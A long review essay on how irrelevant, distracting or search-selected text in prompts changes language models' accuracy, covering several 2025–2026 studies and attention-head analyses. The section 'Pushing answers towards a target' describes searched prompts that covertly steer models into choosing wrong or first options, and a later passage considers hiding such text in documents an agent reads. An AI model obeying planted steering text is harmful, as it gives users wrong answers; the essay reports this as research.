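The choice of symbol also mattered, but the comparison by Shi, Wan and colleagues probably exaggerates the gains. They tried several lengths of slashes and of question marks and reported the best length of each. If seven lengths had no effect and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the seven would still score about 1.4 points too high on average, which is as large as many of the gains they report. Even at their best length, question marks lowered the MATH-500 scores of three of the six models. A fair test would choose the symbol and length on one set of problems and measure the gain on another. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) deliberately selects strings by their effect on a larger scale, searching for gibberish that changes a model's performance.

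Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested untuned, meaningless padding in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They were studying whether giving a model the whole prompt twice improves its answers, and used the padding to check whether the extra length alone could explain any gain. Repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons across seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never significantly lowered it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not improve accuracy. The full stops came after the question, with a note telling the model to ignore them, so this result doesn't directly contradict the one with slashes. It does suggest that repeating the question is a better first thing to try than adding punctuation.

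## Unrelated instructions chosen by search

Zhang and colleagues generated their random letters without regard to effect. In *Spurious Prompts*, Paweł Batorski, Abtin Pourhadi and colleagues instead searched for instructions that seem unrelated to a test but still change a model's score on it. Most of the instructions they found are readable English, such as an order to act as a lighthouse keeper.

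### How the search works

Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, wrote the system prompts, and a different model answered the test questions. Qwen first wrote 24 prompts for each test. It was instructed to avoid the test's subject, so a prompt for arithmetic problems could not mention numbers or calculation. A filter then removed any prompt containing a word from a forbidden list.

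The target model answered a batch of practice questions with each remaining prompt. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 variations on the five highest-scoring prompts, and these went through the same filter and a new batch of questions. After three rounds of variation, the search had covered about 96 prompts. The winner was chosen from the finalists using a separate set of questions, and the published score comes from questions not used in the search. The experiment with rows of slashes lacked this safeguard.

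### Scores on seven tests

Batorski and colleagues ran the search for four target models. They compared the prompts it selected with seven general-purpose prompts, including the usual request to think step by step. They also compared them with prompts from PromptWizard, a search program that is allowed to describe the task in its prompts. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over seven tests ranging from school arithmetic to murder mysteries.

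| Target model | Step-by-step prompt | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Searched prompt for each test | One searched prompt for all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.9 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.4 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

Some of the tests are small. Judging by the scores, they included only 50 murder mysteries, from a set called MuSR, yet these count as much towards the average as 1,319 arithmetic problems. Treating two averages as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 4 points on their difference. The searched prompts therefore did about as well as step-by-step prompting in the two smallest models, and clearly better in the other two.

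### Answers cut off at 256 tokens

Some of the 27B model's scores with ordinary prompts are strangely low. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 83.1% with the step-by-step prompt and 47.3% with a prompt that tells it to think of similar problems first. With its long reasoning mode switched off, the same model scored 95.5% on the same problems in *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

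The likely reason is the limit on response length. Nie and colleagues capped each response at 512 tokens, and Batorski and colleagues at 256. The developer, Qwen, recommends allowing 32,768 tokens for most questions and reports a score of 86.1% on MMLU-Pro. The step-by-step prompt scored 41.9% on the same benchmark.

A response that runs into the limit often stops before it reaches a final answer. Nie and colleagues split the score into two parts:

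accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × c,

where F is the share of responses that finish within the limit, a is the accuracy of those responses, and c is the accuracy of the ones cut short. Suppose that the 27B model gets 95% of its finished answers right and none of the others. If a terser style raises the share that finish from 87% to 97%, the score rises from 83% to 92%. That is about the gain that the search achieved on GSM8K, and it requires no improvement in arithmetic.

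The token limit can have an effect this large. Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, without its reasoning mode, scored 16.6% on the harder problems of MATH-500 with a limit of 256 tokens and 64.4% with a limit of 2,048. At the lower limit, it finished only about a tenth of its responses.

Many of the winning prompts encourage short answers. One for the 27B model includes the line "Keep your words minimal and heavy". The single prompt that this model used for all seven tests has no story. It instructs the model to discard every introduction and explanation and give only "the raw result", and it did as well on average as seven separate prompts. The pattern of gains is also consistent with shorter answers helping. On OpenBookQA, whose easy science questions need little working, the 27B model scored 95.8% with the step-by-step prompt and 95.7% with the searched one. On MMLU-Pro, which takes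 more working, the searched prompt raised its score from 41.9% to 67.1%.

Short answers may also help because large models introduce mistakes by explaining too much, as Hakim (2026) argues in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*. When Hakim limited answers to 50 words in maths and 10 in reading comprehension, the accuracy of four large models rose by 26 points. However, Hakim tested this on 115 problems picked from 1,485 because small models did better on them than large ones. The large models initially got only 40% of these right, so many changes of prompt might have raised their score. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared 31 prompt styles on maths questions and found a trade-off between brevity and accuracy, whatever form the working took. The length limit therefore better explains most of the 27B model's gain.

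On the murder mysteries, though, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored close to chance when its prompt contained only the rule about how to present the answer. Its score rose when Batorski and colleagues added the other parts, such as the role and the list of things not to do, so the format rule alone does not explain the effect. But the full searched prompts averaged 59%, which is only four or five questions out of 50 above the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects. A much better check would be to rerun the prompts with a limit of several thousand tokens, alongside a plain request to "answer briefly".

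### How unrelated the prompts are

Batorski and colleagues used a model's internal representations to compare each prompt with a description of the test. The prompts found by search differed from the test about as much as random prompts, such as a request for a field note about restoring a lighthouse lens. The topics therefore differ, but a story on another topic can still describe how to take an exam.

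For GPQA, for instance, the 27B model's winning prompt is about a sorter who has four tiles, only one of which fits the empty slot. The sorter must place that tile, report its letter and leave the rest, so the prompt in effect describes a multiple-choice question. The same model's prompt for the murder mysteries is about plotting a course by the stars, but it includes the instruction "Identify the correct vector", even though the researchers had discouraged requests for correct answers.

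The resemblance is partly deliberate, because the researchers asked for arithmetic prompts that "subtly induce a disciplined response style" and suggested devices such as "no branching into alternatives".

The winning prompts for MATH-500 are much less relevant. Olmo's prompt casts it as a baker who describes the smell of yeast and the dust on an apron, and the 27B model's prompt is about a scribe copying a forbidden text by candlelight. With these searched prompts, Olmo scored 38.7%, compared with 29% for step-by-step prompting, and the 27B model scored 46%, compared with 33%. These are the best examples of apparently irrelevant text that helps, and the length limit doesn't obviously explain them, because describing a bakery uses up tokens. The models may have ignored the story and solved the problem, but the paper includes no sample responses. With only 100 test questions, even the 13-point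 gap is about as large as the margin of error for separate samples. The terser prompts written for all seven tests scored higher, at 46.7% and 50.7%.

Batorski and colleagues did not measure accuracy with the random prompts from their similarity test, so we can't tell whether the baker prompt helps more than the lighthouse lens prompt would.

### Pushing answers towards a target

The same search can be used for goals other than accuracy. Batorski and colleagues looked for prompts that made models choose the first option, choose a wrong option, or give an even, prime or small number as the answer to a GSM8K problem. They compared these prompts with direct orders such as "Always pick the first answer". The table gives the percentage of responses that met each goal.

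| Goal | Qwen3.5-27B: direct order | Qwen3.5-27B: searched prompt | Qwen3.5-0.8B: direct order | Qwen3.5-0.8B: searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option, GPQA | 92.2 | 99.7 | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| First option, OpenBookQA | 89.9 | 99.9 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Wrong option, GPQA | 71.1 | 72.2 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Wrong option, OpenBookQA | 92.0 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
| Even number | 89.5 | 68.9 | 70.8 | 75.2 |
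| Prime number | 65.7 | 15.4 | 13.4 | 14.4 |
| Number below 10 | 78.0 | 18.3 | 21.8 | 28.0 |

The first-option results are striking, but the text is related to the goal. The researchers told Qwen3.5-27B the target and asked for text that hinted at it without naming it. The published example is set in a cave where only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. In it, when options appear, "the first one is the only presence felt", and the text ends with a request for the letter of the first breath. A reader could easily guess which option to choose. The model followed this hint even more reliably than the direct order, perhaps because the story repeats the hint several times. A direct order of the same length would be a fairer comparison.

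The published prompt for wrong answers is just as explicit. It is about a weaver and includes an instruction to choose the option that "feels like a mistake in the weave". The prompt clearly worked on OpenBookQA, where it raised the 27B model's error rate from about 4% to 81%. The GPQA result is weaker evidence, because random guessing among four options would give 75% wrong answers.

The paper doesn't report how often the models gave even or prime answers without steering. Many correct answers to school arithmetic problems are even, so 69% may be close to normal. The searched prompts for primes, which hint at something that can't be split, produced primes in 14.4–15.4% of answers in all four models. We would expect roughly this result if about 15% of the usual answers are prime and the prompts did very little. Counting the even and prime answers under a neutral prompt would show whether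 the searched prompts changed these rates.

### Gibberish with instructions in it

Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts made mostly of strings such as "b9#yk-w3" and tested them on GPQA. The 27B model scored 55.2% with these prompts, about the same as with a readable prompt found by search (54.4%) and well above its score with the best general prompt (41.1%).

The nonsense still contained some English. The published example for accuracy includes "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and "One char", along with a request for only the option letter. Such a prompt can match the best stories, which is further evidence that the gain comes from short answers.

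Gibberish was much less effective at steering the model toward a specific option. It led the 27B model to choose the first option 56.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the readable prompts. This makes sense if the readable prompts, such as a story about a first breath, work through their meaning, which gibberish lacks.

### Using a prompt on another model

Batorski and colleagues conclude that prompts found by search transfer poorly between models and between tests. To measure transfer between models, they gave the two smallest models the prompts found for Olmo 3 7B. The table compares the resulting accuracy (in per cent) with the accuracy each model reached using prompts found for it.

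| Test | Qwen3.5-0.8B: own prompt | Qwen3.5-0.8B: Olmo's prompt | Llama 3.2 1B: own prompt | Llama 3.2 1B: Olmo's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.2 | 37.8 | 38.7 | 36.5 |
| MATH-500 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 15.3 |
| MedQA | 40.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 38.4 |

The only large loss is Qwen's on GSM8K. The other five are between 1 and about 5 points, so transfer between models looks better than the paper suggests. But neither small model gained much from its own prompts, so there was little gain to lose.

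A prompt can fail badly when moved to a different kind of test. With Olmo's prompt for the medical questions of MedQA, Olmo scored 14.2% on GSM8K and Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.1%. This is probably because MedQA answers are option letters and GSM8K answers are numbers, so a model told to finish with a letter would fail GSM8K even if its arithmetic was correct. In the other direction, Llama still scored 37.2% on MedQA with Olmo's GSM8K prompt, about 3 points less than with its own prompt.

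### Searched text and ordinary text

A search selects exceptional prompts, so its best result is weak evidence of how a typical prompt performs. Suppose 96 unrelated prompts have no effect on average, but their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best prompt would raise accuracy by about 7.5 points, and the worst would lower it by as much. Testing the best one on new questions would confirm its benefit, but the average effect of unrelated prompts would still be zero.

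The results also depend on which model writes the candidates. When the smaller Qwen3.5-4B wrote them, the 27B model scored 79.3% on GSM8K, below its 83.1% with the step-by-step prompt. Publishing the scores of all the first-round candidates would show how often such prompts help or harm before any are selected by score. Even those candidates would not be a random sample of unrelated text, because the instructions for writing them contained hints.

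Selection can also find good prompts in random text. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023) searched for prompts by random sampling. Strings of random vocabulary improved on a human-written baseline by about 10% in relative terms, and using information about the task added less than another 1%. Those strings were also selected for their results, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of an arbitrary string.

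An ordinary user who opens a chat with a pun has not tried 96 puns and kept the most effective, but an attacker might. Batorski and colleagues ask whether prompts found by search could hide malicious instructions from software that looks for explicit commands, but they did not test this. Their prompts also replaced the system prompt, which outsiders normally cannot edit. A more realistic test would put the story about the first breath inside a document that the model has to read.

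## Distractors in long reasoning and in agents' work

An agent that searches the web, calls tools or continues a long conversation collects irrelevant text that nobody chose for its effect. *Lost in the Noise* presents NoisyBench, a test collection that imitates this by putting long stretches of unhelpful text before questions from 11 existing datasets. The paper reports January 2026 tests of seven reasoning models. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was several generations old by the end of that year.

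### What NoisyBench adds

Three of the datasets (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue) contain questions about supplied documents. Three more test reasoning in competition maths (AIME 2025), science (GPQA Diamond) and logic (BBEH-Mini). Another three are multiple-choice tests of alignment, here meaning whether a model's answers fit its developers' intentions. Two of these cover self-awareness and the wish to survive, and the third, BBQ, tests for social bias. The last two are the retail and airline parts of TauBench, where an agent deals with simulated customers.

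Each of the 2,766 questions appears once without added text and once with each of three kinds of noise: random documents, unrelated chats between real users and a chatbot, and "hard negatives", which are passages that look relevant but don't help. The document datasets came with their own hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the others. Most of the added texts are longer than 12,000 tokens.

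Gemini also checked that its passages for NoisyBench neither changed the right answer nor gave it away, and this check removed only 2.7% of the data. In the re-run of Apple's arithmetic experiment, a rival company's model audited the clauses and rejected 88% of them. NoisyBench had stricter instructions about irrelevance, but having a model check its own work is a weak safeguard, especially when that model is then tested on the same data.

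### Where the 80% drop comes from

The table gives each model's simple average across the 11 published scores, in per cent. The last column gives the relative fall that the researchers report with hard negatives.

| Model | No noise | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 35.4 |
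| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 | 34.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 | 43.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 | 80.6 |

The headline drop of "up to 80%" belongs to the weakest model, and it depends on the kind of average. The researchers used the harmonic mean,

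H = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁),

which a single score near zero can pull down almost by itself. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. If it had stayed at 10.2%, the harmonic mean would have fallen by 43% instead of 81%. The model's plain average fell by 45%, and those of the other six by 21–36%, which is still a lot.

The losses also vary widely by task. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points on each of MultihopRAG, MuSiQue and the retail tasks, but less than 5 on AIME and less than 2 on SealQA.

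Length doesn't seem to be the main cause. Random chats were the longest of the added texts, yet hard negatives did more harm in every model. Mixing several kinds of noise also did more harm than the same length of any one kind. There was no neutral filler for comparison, though, so length may explain part of the 6 to 14 points lost with random documents. Missing answers may explain another part. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's GPQA score fell from 30.0% to 17.4% with random documents, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Unrelated documents are unlikely to have led it to wrong options, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer.

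Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ fell from 94.0% to 60.5% with hard negatives, but only to 90.0% with random documents. The researchers cite the larger fall when they say that even random text makes models misaligned. Random chats did lower Gemini's score on the survival questions from 84.4% to 53.7%, but choosing at random between two options would give about 50%, so the model may have lost track of the question rather than developed a stronger preference for survival. In a separate test with disguised harmful requests, random documents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 38% to 49%.

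### Agents and their tools

The NoisyBench team also turned the models into agents with tools such as a search function and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on clean questions but worse with every kind of noise. The researchers suggest that agents rely on whatever their tools return, and that a mistake caused by a distractor becomes input to the next step. This is plausible, but the experiment did not separate it from other ways that using tools can hurt performance.

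Using tools can lower accuracy substantially, even without distracting text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave models GSM8K arithmetic problems with and without distracting text. On the versions without it, GPT-4.1 mini solved 93.2% by reasoning step by step but only 75.4% as an agent with a calculator. Distracting text lowered the step-by-step score by 2 to 4 points and did not lower the agent's score.

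To find the cause, they added the parts of the agent one at a time. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to write in the format of tool calls cost 4.0 points. Having it go through the whole procedure with a dummy tool cost another 37.9, and replacing the dummy with a working calculator recovered 27.8:

−4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8 = −14.1 points.

Most of the harm came from the procedure, perhaps because a model that can already do the sums gains little from a calculator. On HotpotQA, where the agents searched text for facts, the gap was only 0.6 to 2.5 points. A constant loss from the procedure can't explain why NoisyBench's agents did better on clean questions and worse on noisy ones. But because the procedure itself can lower scores, an agent's low score on noisy text isn't enough to show that the noise distracted it.

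*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found no consistent advantage in checking each result before planning the next step, though this might be expected to protect agents. When the search tool returned only its top result, Gemini 3 Flash lost 19 points on a version of HotpotQA if it planned one step at a time and 6.5 if it planned everything in advance. That test removed information rather than adding distractors. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) altered agents' tasks at several stages and found that changes to what the tools returned were especially damaging.

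Documents also contain stray instructions. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, hid three harmless notes, such as "Output as JSON", in each text that a model had to translate, polish or otherwise process. A model passed only if it did the task and ignored all three notes. With reasoning switched off, the smallest Qwen3 model passed 66% of the time and the largest 38%. None of the other models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, was fully reliable.

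In NoisyBench, larger Qwen3 models coped better than small ones, though performance improved little above 8 billion parameters. Greater size may therefore help a model ignore irrelevant facts but make it more likely to act on irrelevant requests. Reasoning also had mixed effects on how models handled the hidden notes. It lowered pass rates for the Qwen3 models with the ordinary design, which had up to 32 billion parameters, and raised them for the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

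### Four remedies

The NoisyBench team tried to make three of the smaller models more resistant to distractors. They used a prompt designed for finding evidence in long texts, fine-tuning on sample answers to noisy questions, and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded only the right final answer, while the other, called RARE, also rewarded copying or paraphrasing the useful evidence into a marked part of the reasoning. The table gives plain averages of the published scores with hard negatives.

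| Model | Untreated | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Reward for answer | Reward for answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 35.5 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.9 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

For the two small models, most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the reward for evidence added 2 or 3 points. The largest model gained little from any of the training. Its 2.4-point gain with RARE is hard to interpret because the model scored 40.5 before training in the main test but 50.3 in this one, and the difference is unexplained.

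The most striking published gain is probably a misprint. The researchers report that RARE raised Qwen3-4B's harmonic mean with random documents from 35.7 to 55.5, an improvement of 55%. But the harmonic mean of the 11 scores behind the second figure is about 44.6, which would be an improvement of 25%.

Fine-tuning did badly, which they attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. It may also have done badly because it cut training texts off at 8,192 tokens, well short of most of the test's distractors, although reinforcement learning helped even with prompts limited to 4,096 tokens.

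The fourth remedy was context engineering, in which software rewrites the prompt or keeps notes for the model. Three such methods helped little, sometimes because they removed useful information along with the noise.

### Longer reasoning about simple puzzles

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that a passage is irrelevant, but also more chances to use it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) studied this with puzzles that need almost no reasoning. In one, you have a cat and a dog, there is a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams, and the task is to work out how many animals you have. Every puzzle of this type has the answer 2 and contains one to five distractors.

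Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all the puzzles correctly. As Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90%, or to about 80% when the distractors were computer code. In its written reasoning, the model often reached the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use every number in the prompt. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less on the probability puzzles, perhaps partly because o3 wrote less. On the code puzzles, o3 did better with more reasoning.

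In a second test, Gema and colleagues let the models choose how much to write, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractors, about 70% of DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right, compared with 30% of its longest. But when they asked R1 to reason for longer, its accuracy did not fall. A confused model may write more, so the gap between short and long answers doesn't show that length caused the mistakes. The same objection applies to NoisyBench, where the researchers also ranked answers by length and found that longer ones were less accurate whenever hard negatives were present.

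Using these puzzles, the NoisyBench team also found a link between wrong answers and attention to distractors. This doesn't show that the attention caused the errors, because a model may attend to a sentence in order to reject it. Blocking attention to one sentence at a time, as Hong and colleagues did with medical questions, is a better test of cause.

Familiar wording can mislead a model even without a distractor. One puzzle mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox, a well-known problem in probability, and began to solve it. o3 became more accurate when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

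Gema and colleagues also had models predict students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this. On ordinary arithmetic tests, including GSM-IC, whose problems contain irrelevant sentences, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

### Trivia about cats

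A better-known study, *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), added distracting text to maths problems. The researchers used GPT-4o to find additions that made DeepSeek V3 fail, then tried those on the stronger DeepSeek R1. They picked three that could follow any problem: the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", advice about saving 20% of your earnings, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

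Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. In the results of the paper's first version, from March 2025, the sentence had no effect on R1 (1.0 times the usual error rate) and a small effect on a smaller model trained on R1's answers (1.24 times). The savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the suggested answer multiplied it by 2.0.

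The tripling that they report for R1, from 1.5% to 4.5%, counts a problem as a failure if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer. That gives the model three chances to fail. If the additions did nothing and each attempt failed independently 1.5% of the time, the combined rate would be

1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%.

This doesn't prove that the additions had no effect, because real failures tend to fall on the same hard problems, which would make the chance figure lower. But the test had only 225 problems, and 1.5% of those is three or four.

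The suggested answer is the addition most likely to have a real effect, and it is hardly irrelevant to the problem. In one geometry problem, R1 normally found the correct length of 61. With the question about 175 added, its response grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. It found no solution that fitted and settled on 175 because "the problem suggests" it, much as GPT-4o followed the joke about single-stranded DNA. Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* reports that a later version of the study, which used 1,000 GSM8K problems, found increases in errors of up to 700%, and that vague numerical guesses were again the most harmful addition.

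### Shakespeare before a maths problem

Text unrelated to the problem can have the opposite effect on reasoning length. Rodionov and colleagues put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level maths problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average number of reasoning tokens.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Tokens alone | Tokens after Shakespeare |
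|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

With 400 problems, the margin of error on the difference between two runs is about 6 points if the runs are treated as separate samples. The loss for gpt-oss-120b is therefore too big to be due to chance. The losses for Gemini and Kimi could be due to chance, although all five models moved in the same direction.

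The models took nearly as long to reach a first answer but spent much less time checking it. On an easier problem set, Qwen3-32B's reasoning shrank by 12% before the first answer and by 36% after it. Rodionov and colleagues then took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write the ending again. It ended its reasoning there 21% of the time with only the problem in the prompt and 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote "Wait" half as often. Since the reasoning up to that point was identical, the context must have caused the difference. The model's stated confidence in the same unfinished reasoning also rose.

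Less checking probably explains only part of the drop in scores. Reasoning shrank most, by 74%, when Gemini 3 Flash answered a GPQA question after an unrelated one in the same chat, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. After Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on prompts with irrelevant text, adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare barely shortened its reasoning but still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before fine-tuning.

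Making the models check again helped somewhat. After the line "Wait, let's check everything again", Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when Shakespeare stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when it was removed. An instruction to use maximum effort raised Gemma's and Qwen's scores by 3 or 4 points but lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 2.

### When reasoning protects a model

These results can be reconciled with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a little reasoning made answers much steadier after random letters were added. Much depends on how closely the added text resembles the task. A model can't use random letters, so reasoning mostly gives it a chance to correct its own mistakes. A probability in a counting puzzle looks relevant to the calculation, and more reasoning gives the model more chances to use it. In NoisyBench, models wrote more and scored lower as the distractors became more similar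 to the question. Shakespeare made them write less, and extra checking was useful in that case.

The amount of reasoning matters too. GPT-5.4 became steadier with only a little reasoning. Claude Opus 4 wrote far more, but about puzzles it could already answer without reasoning, so its score had almost no room to rise.

Models also differ, and newer ones seem less distractible, though few of these tests compare generations directly. In *QMFOL* (2026), a set of logic problems with up to 20 irrelevant rules, GPT-5.4 at high effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy than most other models. For Qwen3-32B, the least robust model, 600 tokens of plain padding made little difference, so the rules themselves, not the added length, lowered its accuracy. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added up to 128 irrelevant rules to problems that take four steps to solve. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning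 model from early 2025, fell to 65% accuracy with 64 irrelevant rules, while the smaller and newer Qwen3.5-9B still got every problem right with 128.

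## How an irrelevant sentence weakens the right answer inside the network

A language model completing "The capital of Germany is" gives "Berlin" a lower logit if the prompt starts with "Computers are useful", even though that sentence doesn't suggest another city. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens inside five open base models, which have no chat training: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

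### Attention heads and the running sum

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token. The list starts as a description of the token itself, and each layer in turn adds its output to those numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The model calculates the next token's logits from the final sum at the last position, which in this example is the word "is".

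Two kinds of component add to the sum. MLP layers work on one token at a time and often add facts associated with it. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head gives every token it can draw on a weight a, and the weights add up to 1. If w stands for what the head would carry over from a token, then

head's contribution = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Because the heads' contributions are added together, researchers can remove or replace one contribution and run the rest of the network as usual. They need such interventions because a large attention weight doesn't prove that a token influenced the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites studies that changed attention patterns drastically without changing the model's predictions.

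### What a lower logit does to the odds

The table shows how different openings changed the logit of "Berlin". The last column is e raised to the power of that change. This is the factor by which the odds of "Berlin" against a rival are multiplied when the rival's logit stays the same.

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in logit | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | 122 |
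| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | 6.0 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | 0.07 |

If "Berlin" was nine times as likely as "Bonn", a fall of 1.1 would leave it three times as likely, so the answer would probably not change. If the two had been almost equally likely, the same fall could change the answer.

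Across all the factual prompts, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit in Llama by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the strongest rival shrank by only 0.28 because the rivals' logits fell too. The odds of the right answer against that rival therefore dropped by about a quarter, rather than the three quarters expected if the rival's logit had stayed the same. Encyclopedia passages of about 100 tokens reduced the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5 7B, the short sentences raised the right answer's logit by about 0.5, so the direction of the effect on that logit depends on the model.

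For short sentences, Kukreja and colleagues also picked the most damaging one from a pool for each question by default. Randomly chosen sentences produced the same internal pattern but did less damage.

### Following the sentence through the network

In these measurements, the sentence about computers did not appear to stop the model from retrieving what it knows about Germany. At the word "Germany", the MLP layers added facts associated with Germany about as strongly with the irrelevant sentence as without it. They also added associated words at "Computers", so this happens for irrelevant words as well as relevant ones.

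Some heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the information at one source token while holding the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the replacement word. When they removed an earlier cue that matched the end of the prompt, so that there was no pattern to continue, the heads kept 7–26% of their copying effect. Kukreja and colleagues call this remainder "parroting".

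Copying alone doesn't explain why the irrelevant sentence weakens "Berlin". When the researchers stopped eight copying heads from using that sentence, the right answer's logit changed by between −0.01 and +0.11. Another group of heads, which picks out possible answers in the middle layers, gave only about 1% of its attention to unrelated text, compared with 19–27% to the right answer when the context stated it.

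The middle layers do matter, however. The researchers ran each model with the irrelevant sentence but replaced the output of all middle-layer heads at the last position with their output from a run without it. In the four models other than Qwen, this restored 41–90% of the lost logit. The replacement also removed 45–87% of the benefit when the added sentence stated the answer, so it is too blunt to use as a remedy. Blocking these heads from drawing on the sentence directly recovered at most 0.17. Much of the interference must therefore reach them indirectly, perhaps through question words that come after the sentence and already carry information from it.

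### The heads that support the answer less

To find the heads involved, Kukreja and colleagues multiplied each head's attention to the irrelevant sentence by the drop in its direct support for the right answer. They call the heads with the highest scores intrusion heads. In Llama, 17 of the top 20 are in the last third of the network.

With the irrelevant sentence present, these heads gave it some of their attention, promoted words related to it and contributed less to the right answer. The information they carried over from "Computers" had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Their contribution fell because the rest of their input, mostly the question, now added less support.

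In Llama, the irrelevant sentence took little attention away from the question. The intrusion heads gave the sentence 9 percentage points of their attention, but 8 of those came from the marker at the start of the text. A likelier explanation for the weaker right answer is that the information at the question's tokens had itself changed. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, the sentence took 25 points, of which 11 came from the start marker and 9 from the words that specify what the question asks for.

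Much of the weakening may come from having any text at all before the question, rather than from what the irrelevant sentence says. The researchers compared the sentence with neutral filler of the same number of tokens. The sentence still promoted its own words more than the filler did, but much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared. A clear difference in support remained only for long passages in Qwen and GPT-2 XL.

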